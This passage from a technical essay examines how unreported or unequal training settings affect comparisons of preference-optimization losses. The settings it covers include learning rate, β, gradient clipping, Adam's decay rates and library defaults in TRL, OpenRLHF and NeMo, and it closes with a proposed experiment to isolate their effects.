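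The KL penalty may explain much of the remaining difference in drift. In a separate test, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 lowered KL from about 1.0 to 0.3 with almost no change in accuracy. In P²O, β strengthens the preference term but not the separate KL penalty. Increasing β from 0.05 to 0.5 raised KL from 0.8 to 1.2, whereas a stronger KL penalty would be expected to lower it.

The evidence that P²O produces better models is weak. Each dataset had only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, so a single run's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In the main results for GPT-2 on HH-RLHF, P²O beat DPO by 0.62 to 0.58, but in the stability results for the same model and dataset, DPO led by 0.560 to 0.547. On Orca, a reasoning dataset, DPO beat P²O by 7 points with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and by 14 points with the medium-sized GPT-2. A second method,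 PKTO, adds ratio clipping to a different preference loss and did better, with an accuracy of 0.593 and a KL of 0.41 in the stability comparison.

All the methods used AdamW with a maximum gradient norm of 1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. But over two passes through 400 pairs in batches of eight, DPO made 100 updates, while P²O made 300 because it updated three times per batch. P²O's lower KL is more impressive given the extra updates, but those updates may also explain any gain in accuracy. When P²O was limited to one update per batch, its accuracy was only 0.51. Training DPO for 300 updates with the same KL penalty would show whether ratio clipping helps.

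## What papers report and what their code sets

Rafailov and colleagues report using RMSprop for the original DPO experiments, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a linear warmup of 150 steps, batches of 64 pairs, and a β of 0.1 (0.5 for a summarization task). Their description leaves out the clipping threshold, ε, and what happens to the learning rate after warmup.

The released code clips gradients at a norm of 10. Its configuration has an entry for warmup but none for decay, so the learning rate apparently stays at its peak until training ends. In the instructions for the code, Rafailov and colleagues discuss batch size, precision and β but not clipping. They write that for someone switching to a different model, the only other options worth changing are those of the DPO loss.

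Another team might train with the paper's learning rate in TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives the same default learning rate, 10⁻⁶, but the defaults also include AdamW, a max gradient norm of 1, and a linear decay of the learning rate to zero with no warmup. Summed over 2,000 steps, the learning rate comes to about 0.0019 with the original code and 0.0010 with TRL, although both teams could report "a learning rate of 10⁻⁶".

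For one PPO baseline in the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues write only that it used the hyperparameters in the TRL library. Those can change between versions, so a description like this is complete only with a version number. In version 0.5.0, PPO has no gradient clipping by default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

### SimPO and Tulu 3

*SimPO* (2024) describes its training more fully: Adam, batches of 128 pairs, one epoch, and a cosine schedule with 10% warmup. It argues that earlier research may have underestimated how much tuning matters and therefore used weak baselines. It therefore searched four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for each method. Its implementation details leave out the max norm, Adam's decay rates and ε.

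They also list the learning rates chosen for SimPO but only the search range for the methods compared with it. The highest rate in that range is 3.3 times the lowest, so one method could have been trained at more than three times the learning rate of another.

*Tulu 3* (2024) is an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its final DPO runs used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with linear decay. In earlier tuning runs with a length-normalized DPO loss, β = 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the average benchmark score was 57.3 after one epoch and 53.4 after three. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ raised the three-epoch score to 56.1.

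Ai2 also released the code and scripts. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* gives the length-normalized loss as the default, so someone who runs the program unchanged and calls the result "DPO" has trained with a different loss from the original DPO loss. The documentation doesn't mention gradient clipping or list the gradient norm among the logged metrics. TRL logs the norm before clipping, so a reader of the logs can check how often the threshold took effect.

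### Library defaults

OpenRLHF is another open library for preference training. The table compares the defaults listed in its *Common CLI Options* with those of TRL's DPO trainer. The TRL defaults are from the development version at a time when the latest stable release was 1.10.0.

| Setting | TRL, DPO trainer | OpenRLHF 0.10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
| Decay rates (ρ1, ρ2) | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.95 |
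| ε | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Max norm | 1 | Adjustable, no default listed with the option |
| Schedule | Linear decay to zero | Cosine decay to 10% of the peak |
| Warmup | None | 3% of steps |
| Precision | bfloat16 computation | bfloat16 |

The two schedules give budgets within about 10% of each other for the same peak rate and number of steps. The difference in ρ2 could matter more, because after gradients shrink, Adam returns to full-sized steps much sooner with 0.95 than with 0.999. Moving an experiment from one library to the other can therefore change how fast the policy moves late in a run.

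NVIDIA's NeMo software is harder to put in such a table because *nemo_microservices.types.customization.dpo_parameters* (version 25.12.0) lists the default max norm as "None". This probably leaves the choice to the training service rather than turning clipping off, since another option in the same list also has the value "None" although its description gives the default as false.

NVIDIA recommends raising the max norm, for example to 5, if training seems "overly conservative", and lowering it to about 0.5 if training is unstable. This uses clipping as a regularizer, but changing the max norm may make little difference with Adam, which cancels most clipping.

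NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* covers version 0.6.0 of a separate library. It lists five DPO-specific parameters, all of which concern the loss. If the user doesn't choose a configuration file, the program loads an example file that supplies the remaining settings.

### How a default reaches the results

TRL's DPO trainer inherits its max norm of 1 from Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer, which people also use for unrelated tasks, so the value wasn't chosen specifically for DPO. Hugging Face lists four settings whose defaults differ between the two trainers. They include the learning rate, which is 10⁻⁶ for DPO instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but not the max norm.

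A paper's experiments can use the default clipping value without anyone writing it down. SimPO's experiments used code based on Hugging Face's alignment-handbook, a collection of training recipes. Configuration files in this format often set the learning rate, schedule, warmup and precision but omit the max norm and Adam's constants, so a run with such a file clips gradients at the default norm of 1. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes another preference-optimization method, adopted SimPO's general settings and also started from the alignment-handbook code.

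The number of GPUs can act as a hidden regularizer. Hugging Face's shortest DPO example, which trains a model on UltraFeedback, specifies only the model and the dataset. By default, TRL processes eight pairs per GPU at each step and trains for three epochs. For 60,000 pairs, this takes 22,500 steps on one GPU and about 2,800 on eight. The same script therefore has a learning-rate budget of 0.011 on one GPU and 0.0014 on eight, an eightfold difference.

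Two scripts with identical hyperparameters can also store the weights in different number formats, depending on how they load the model. If the user gives TRL the name of a model, TRL loads the weights in 32-bit format by default. If the user loads the model first and then passes it to the trainer, the weights keep the format they were loaded in. Recent versions of Hugging Face's model-loading library take that format from the model's configuration, which often specifies bfloat16. In bfloat16, rounding erases every update to a weight of 0.02 at TRL's default learning rate, unless another part of the system keeps a 32-bit copy.

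A setting in a launch script can also differ from the one the program uses. OpenRLHF lets users train most weight matrices with a newer optimizer, Muon, and the remaining weights with Adam. OpenRLHF reports that before version 0.10.2, the weights trained with Adam used Muon's learning rate of 0.02 without warning, which ruined the pretrained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) over about the first 100 steps. If a launch script set Adam's learning rate to 10⁻⁶, a paper that reported that value would have understated the actual rate by a factor of 20,000.

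People who reproduce a paper often have to look outside it for its settings. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* collects TRL configurations for published methods, with comments that give the source of many values. For Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the batch size and KL weight come from the code repository. For GSPO, another variant, the KL weight of zero comes from a comment in a GitHub discussion. Neither configuration sets a learning rate, a max norm or Adam's constants, so a reproduction can match every listed value and still take different optimizer steps from the original.

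### Settings in four recent papers

Reporting varies widely even among papers that describe their training in some detail. The four papers below illustrate this but are not a survey. They came from a search for preference-optimization papers that discuss hyperparameters, which favors papers with good reporting. Two are SimPER and the learning-rate study by Mahadik and colleagues. The other two are *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which trains models with DPO on several kinds of preferences in sequence, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which studies preference pairs built from weak data.

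A dash means the paper's main description of its training settings omits the value, which may still appear elsewhere in the paper or in its code.

| Paper | Learning rate | Schedule and warmup | Max norm | ρ1, ρ2 | ε | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadik and colleagues | Grid | Linear, 10% | 1 | 0.9, 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | bfloat16 |
| *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Cosine, 10% | 1 | – | – | bfloat16 |
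| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Searched | Cosine, 3% | – | 0.9, 0.95 | – | – |
| *SimPER* | Searched for each method | Cosine, 10% | – | – | – | – |

All four papers report the schedule and either the learning rate or how it was chosen. Only the hyperparameter study reports ε. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used OpenRLHF code for training, and its decay rates and warmup match that library's defaults, although the paper attributes the decay rates to earlier research.

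SimPER's full title describes preference alignment "without hyperparameters". This is true of its loss, which has no β or target margin to tune. The learning rate still had to be tuned over four values, the same four as in SimPO.

### Unreported settings and unequal settings

An unreported setting makes a result harder to reproduce, but it doesn't necessarily favor any method. If every run in SimPO's comparison clipped gradients at 1, the unreported threshold can't by itself explain why one method beat another. Only a setting that differs between methods can bias the comparison directly, and it can do so even if the paper reports it.

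*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* fully reports a large difference in training length between its datasets. It used the same peak learning rate and schedule for all of them, but the number of steps per stage ranged from about 58 on one part of HelpSteer2 to 875 on UltraFeedback. The corresponding budgets are about 0.0015 and 0.022, so comparing forgetting between these datasets also means comparing budgets that differ by a factor of 15.

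Comparing methods at equal settings isn't always fair, however. IPO starts with much larger gradients than DPO, so under SGD a learning rate that suits one could ruin training with the other. Even with Adam, their best learning rates may differ because the two losses have different shapes.

The problem also arises within a single paper that proposes several methods. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways to improve a policy's answers while limiting undesirable properties such as harmfulness. PD-DPO first trains one policy with ordinary DPO, then uses it to help train a second policy with a modified DPO loss. PD-IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, as IPO does. It is reasonable to tune the learning rate separately for each loss, but if the chosen rates or schedules differ, a gap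 in performance may not be due to the loss alone. Reporting KL for each policy would show whether one had moved farther.

A baseline can also be trained differently from the original method. KTO, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, originally used RMSprop. The SimPO paper trained it with Adam, like all the other methods in its comparison. Sharing an optimizer removes one difference between the methods, but the result is weaker evidence of how KTO performs with its original recipe.

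Tuning effort can also be unequal. *SimPO* lists search ranges that, combined with its four learning rates, give 48 possible settings for SimPO, 12 for DPO and 64 for SLiC-HF, another baseline. If the researchers tried every combination and kept the best score for each method, they had four times as many chances to find a good setting or get a lucky result with SimPO as with DPO.

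## Whether differences between methods survive equal tuning

A single team can separate the effect of a loss from the effect of its tuning by tuning every method with the same care. Teams that have tried this mostly found small or inconsistent differences between DPO and its closest relatives, but at least one difference between types of loss has persisted.

### Two studies from 2024

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter Falcon model to reason through grade-school math problems. The preferred answers were correct solution steps, and the rejected ones were the same steps with random digits. They tuned four methods separately and tested each on 1,319 problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model solved 58.9% of them with DPO, 56.4% with IPO, 54.6% with KTO, and 55.4% with ORPO, which combines learning from demonstrations and preferences in one stage.

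None of the three newer methods, IPO, KTO and ORPO, improved on DPO here. DPO's lead over IPO could be chance, since the standard error of such a difference is up to about 1.9 points. Its 4.3-point lead over KTO is less likely to be chance. KTO and ORPO did no better than ordinary training on the correct solutions, which reached 55.4%.

In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same warning about weak baselines as the SimPO paper. For every method, they tried eight learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. The models trained on answers they had generated, with another language model picking the better ones. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

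| Trained model | Model that picked the better answers | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 8B | 72.9% | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 70B | 73.1% | 71.3% | 85.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 70B | 67.8% | 65.5% | 61.1% |

The methods still performed differently after a search over the same learning rates. SimPO beat DPO by 12 points in one row and lost by 3 to 7 points in the others. On Llama, better labels raised SimPO's win rate by 18.6 points and DPO's by only 0.3. Tuning probably doesn't explain a gap this large, but a single row is little help in choosing a loss for another model or dataset.

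### Eight losses on one grid

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a much larger comparison, which took about 651 GPU-days. It covered eight losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the scores of the two answers. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, with separate terms for the preferred and the rejected answer. ASFT's loss, for example, is

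−log σ(βr_w) − log σ(−βr_l)

where r_w and r_l are the log-odds of the two answers.

ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, and they learned from demonstrations and preferences at the same time. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave both methods a β and a separate demonstration stage, as the other six methods already had. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the separate stage raised ORPO's win rate on a chat benchmark from 14.8% to 24.1%, without changing how ORPO compares the two answers. DPO scored 23.4%, which is within the margin of error of ORPO's new score.

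Tuning β had an even larger effect on ASFT. Compared with the original loss (β = 1) at its best learning rate, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points on summarization and 8.3 on chat. The gains for ORPO were 7.0 and 3.5 points. A paper that left ASFT's β at 1 could have reported a large advantage on summarization for almost any competing loss.

For the main comparison, the researchers tried at least six values of β for each loss and up to four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. All the losses shared the same remaining settings: Adam with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, a max norm of 2, batches of 128 pairs, and linear decay after a 3% warmup. The best β at eight billion parameters ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1 for SimPO, so no single value could have suited every loss.

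On summarization, a three-billion-parameter Llama model beat the reference summaries more than 90% of the time with seven of the eight loss functions, and 87.2% of the time with the eighth, ASFT. With 500 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the other seven means little. The task may be too easy to separate them.

Chat was harder. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on UltraFeedback. In this benchmark, a language model judges the answers, and the win rates are corrected for length.

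| Loss | Type | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, mean of best three settings | Best learning rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 10⁻⁶ |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
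| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the smaller model, all eight losses scored within 1.1 points of one another, but with the larger one, the pairwise losses led by an average of 5.1 points. Differences within the pairwise group were small and depended on how one summarizes the tuning results. ORPO had the best single result but came last in its group on the average of each loss's three best settings.

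### The lead of the pairwise losses

To test the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses at eight billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of splitting the eight losses into two groups of four. The actual split gave the largest difference, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can produce. The p-value would be the same for a gap of 1 point or 20, as long as every pairwise loss scored above every pointwise one. All four chat measures gave this p-value, but they aren't independent tests because all four are based on the same methods trained on the same data.

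Extra tuning of the pairwise losses can't explain the gap. If the researchers trained every combination they list, they tried 112 settings for the four pointwise losses at this size and 67 for the four pairwise ones. SimPO, a pairwise loss, had 7 settings, all with the same learning rate, while NCA, a pointwise loss, had 36, yet SimPO scored 4.4 points higher.

The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest rate tested, so an even lower one might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tested and might have gained from a higher one. But on Mistral 7B, all four pairwise losses also did best at the lowest rate, and every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one.

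The pattern also appeared in mathematics, where no language model judges the answers. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 31.5% to 32.8% for the pairwise losses and 30.8% to 31.0% for the pointwise ones. At seven billion parameters, the two ranges overlapped.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect the explanation is that pointwise losses use up model capacity on shifting both answers' scores together, leaving less for harder pairs. A pairwise loss doesn't directly shift the scores together, because adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged. A pointwise loss usually does. For ASFT with β = 1, r_w = 2 and r_l = 1, the derivatives with respect to the two scores are σ(2) − 1 = −0.12 and σ(1) = 0.73. They add up to 0.61, so training pushes the scores down overall, even though the preferred answer is already ahead.

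They tested the idea with tiny neural networks on synthetic data, choosing the best of seven learning rates for each loss and averaging over 1,000 seeds. When some prompts had higher scores than others for both answers, pairwise losses did better in networks with three hidden units. The gap was unclear with one unit and vanished with more than four. Without such differences between prompts, all the losses were equally accurate.

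A more direct check on the math problems kept the scoring formula fixed and changed only whether the loss compared the two scores or treated them separately. The pairwise version was ahead in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

The pairwise lead therefore looks like a real effect of the loss, at least for some combinations of model and task. It is still smaller than the 8.3 points ASFT gained on chat from tuning β.

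### How a shared setting can favor one loss

The best settings for two methods can differ greatly. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026) show this for optimizers in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, using matrix problems small enough that a full sweep of learning rates takes little compute. The best rates for different optimizers typically differed by a factor of 30 to 1,000, so any shared rate was far from ideal for at least one of them. After separate tuning, the Muon optimizer lost its reported advantage on two kinds of problem. It kept a clear lead on a third, which required all entries of the factors to be nonnegative, and in one case there AdamW's final error was about four million times as large as Muon's.

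A shared max norm can cause a similar problem for preference losses. With β = 0.1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin Δ starts at 0.05 for DPO and 10 for IPO. Suppose all pairs have the same margin, the margin's gradient always has norm 10, and the max norm is 1.

| Margin Δ | DPO gradient norm | DPO after clipping | IPO gradient norm | IPO after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
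| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2 | 1 |

Clipping never affects DPO here because the derivative of its loss is always smaller than β, which keeps the gradient norm below the threshold of 1. IPO's gradient norm exceeds that threshold until the margin is within 0.05 of its target of 5.

Under SGD, clipping cuts IPO's first step to a hundredth of its length. It also removes the gradual slowdown that a squared loss normally produces near its target. Doubling the shared clipping threshold would double the length of most IPO steps and leave DPO's steps unchanged, so the choice of threshold could determine which method looks better.

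Adam cancels the constant part of this difference, so IPO's first steps are no larger than DPO's, with or without clipping. The change in the gradient over time matters more. Without clipping, IPO's gradient falls to a fifth of its initial size as the margin rises from 0 to 4, which shortens Adam's steps for a long time if ρ2 = 0.999 but only briefly if ρ2 = 0.95. With clipping, the steps stay at full size for both values of ρ2. The effect of the max norm depends on ρ2, and an experiment that varies only one of them could miss this interaction.

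The difference in how IPO and DPO weight pairs within a batch doesn't cancel either. IPO weights a pair at Δ = 0 five times as heavily as a pair at Δ = 4, compared with 1.25 times under DPO. Clipping the whole batch's gradient leaves these ratios unchanged, so the difference comes from the losses.

The contrast was probably even greater in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. Their best β at eight billion parameters was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, which gives starting derivatives of 0.0015 and 1,000. With a max norm of 2, clipping would affect the first step only if the margin's gradient were longer than about 1,300 for DPO or 0.002 for IPO. The margin's gradient had a length of about 250 in Kruzhilov's runs, which used a different model and trained far fewer weights. Clipping may therefore have affected nearly every IPO step and few DPO steps. IPO still scored 1.4 points higher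 than DPO, so the shared threshold can't have hurt it badly, perhaps because Adam with ρ2 = 0.95 cancelled most of the effect.

A clipping threshold can also affect some prompts more than others. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance worked better than training on all of them. If those prompts also produce the largest gradients, clipping would shrink some of the most useful updates.

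### Twenty variants with default settings

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) kept the settings fixed instead of tuning each method. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with DPO and 19 of its variants, using five seeds for each. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. SimPO was 11.5 points worse.

Li trained DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1. IPO scored 52.4%, at least as well as DPO, even though its starting derivative was 200 times larger. This is the expected result if AdamW cancels most of the difference in scale.

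The shared β was a poor choice for SimPO, which averages log-probabilities per token. With β = 0.1 and a target margin γ of 0.5, SimPO's gradient falls to half its maximum only when the preferred answer's average is 5 nats per token higher than the rejected answer's, or about 150 times the probability per token. Chen and colleagues searched β values of 2.5, 5 and 10 for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results on Qwen2.5 math models with β = 20, and at seven billion parameters the gradient fell to half its maximum at a difference of 0.8 nats per token.

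The poor β may explain much of SimPO's deficit, but its effect evidently depends on the model. With the same β and learning rate, SimPO scored 85.8% at seven billion parameters, the best of the five methods Li tested, while DPO scored 83.9%. (Li trained this model with LoRA, but LoRA and full fine-tuning differed little in a test at three billion parameters.) Part of the change came from formatting, because SimPO's answers at this size followed the required format unusually well, which raised its score under strict grading.

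Li argues that tuning each of the 20 variants separately would take a very large number of runs, and that many practitioners use default settings anyway. Li accepts that tuning might close some of the gaps but thinks it is unlikely to change the conclusion, because no variant came out significantly ahead.

This is a fair defense of the experiment as a test of default settings, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that the losses are equally good. Mahadik and colleagues found that a poor learning rate and β can erase a model's entire gain from DPO. Li's test also had little power to detect improvements. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and still missed the significance threshold, which Li had made stricter to allow for 19 comparisons. The test would almost certainly have missed gains of one or two points.

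Li also found that the training program did not use the seed when ordering the data, so supposedly separate runs could be identical. After fixing this, Li repeated five of the methods with three seeds each, and their ranking did not change. Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss under every seed. This is hard to reconcile with the published accuracies, which vary between seeds for all 20.

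### Comparisons at equal KL

Even if two methods are equally well tuned, one may score higher because its policy has moved farther from the reference model. Researchers can check this by plotting quality against KL, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO and PPO.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used the trade-off between reward and KL as its main measure. A version of DPO that collected new answers during training reached a higher reward than ordinary DPO, and a language-model judge also preferred its answers. The advantage came mainly from additional data, so it is weak evidence about the choice of loss.

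*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with KLQ, a method that estimates the value of each possible next token. Varying the strength of the KL penalty gave a range of policies for each method, and the resulting curves were very similar on both summarization and dialogue. The paper attributes most of the remaining differences to noise. KLQ used default settings that earlier work had tuned for PPO, so it might have come out ahead with its own tuning.

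For preference losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rate against KL, using the best learning rate for each β. At eight billion parameters, the pairwise losses reached higher win rates than the pointwise ones, though the confidence intervals overlapped. At three billion, the two groups did not clearly differ. These plots make it less likely that the pairwise lead comes only from drift, but the overlap leaves this uncertain. All the runs also used the same max norm and the same pair of decay rates.

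Chen and colleagues measured movement by the log-likelihood of the preferred answers, which usually falls during DPO. As it fell, win rates first rose and then declined. They therefore added a penalty that takes effect only after the log-likelihood has dropped by more than an allowance δ:

λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x) − δ)

They used a slightly different form of the penalty for SimPO, which has no reference model. On Llama, SimPO's best win rate was 85.9% with the penalty and 85.3% without it. But with the penalty, the preferred answers lost less probability, ending with an average negative log-likelihood of 2.03 per token instead of 2.47. So two policies with nearly the same win rate had moved by different amounts, at least on the preferred answers. Like the margin, negative log-likelihood can't replace KL.

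### Settings that remain untested

Researchers have now seriously tested the learning rate and β several times. Tuning them can erase or reverse a gap between loss functions, and the best values differ between methods. Some gaps remain after tuning, notably the lead of pairwise methods and the large but inconsistent differences between DPO and SimPO.

None of these comparisons reports varying the max norm or Adam's constants. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned the most carefully, kept both fixed, so their results can't show how much these settings contribute to the remaining gaps. Because Adam cancels constant factors, the contribution may well be smaller than that of β or the learning rate. But in the robot-control experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, training details that PPO and TRPO could share often mattered more than the choice between them, so the effect may not be negligible.

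### A decisive experiment

An experiment could measure this with about as much compute as Gorbatovski and colleagues used. It would train copies of a single eight-billion-parameter model, the size at which they found a clear gap on chat, on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, SimPO and a pointwise loss such as NCA.

Each loss would get 16 trial runs to find its best learning rate and loss settings. SimPO has an extra setting, γ, but would get no extra trials. The learning rates should range from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, and the range should be wider if the best value falls at the edge. The final scores would come from a different set of prompts and a different judge than those used to choose the settings, so that results that were lucky during the search don't inflate the final scores.

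The researchers would repeat this search under six optimizer configurations: ρ2 at 0.95 or 0.999, combined with no clipping, a shared max norm of 1, or a max norm equal to each loss's median gradient norm. The last option clips about half the steps for every loss, whatever its scale. Each configuration needs its own search because clipping can change the best learning rate.

Running 16 trials for each combination of four losses and six configurations takes 384 runs. Training the best setting for each combination with five new seeds adds 120, for a total of 504. The runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues took at least three hours on eight GPUs, or one GPU-day, so the training would take roughly 500 GPU-days. Shortening the trial runs could reduce this considerably.

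Li's accuracies for DPO had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. With that much variation, the difference between two losses has a standard error of 1.4 points over five seeds. Five seeds should usually be enough to detect a five-point gap, but detecting a two-point gap reliably would take about 20 seeds per loss. The researchers would also have to confirm that each seed changes the order of the data.

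For every run, researchers would record the gradient norm before clipping, the share of steps that clipping affected, and the KL per answer and per token. They would then plot quality against KL and compare the loss functions where their curves overlap.

If the pairwise losses beat NCA at equal KL in all six configurations, their lead would not depend on clipping or ρ2. If the ranking of IPO and DPO reversed when the max norm changed, a comparison at a single max norm would be unreliable. Based on the arithmetic above, clipping should matter most for IPO with ρ2 = 0.999 and very little for DPO with ρ2 = 0.95.
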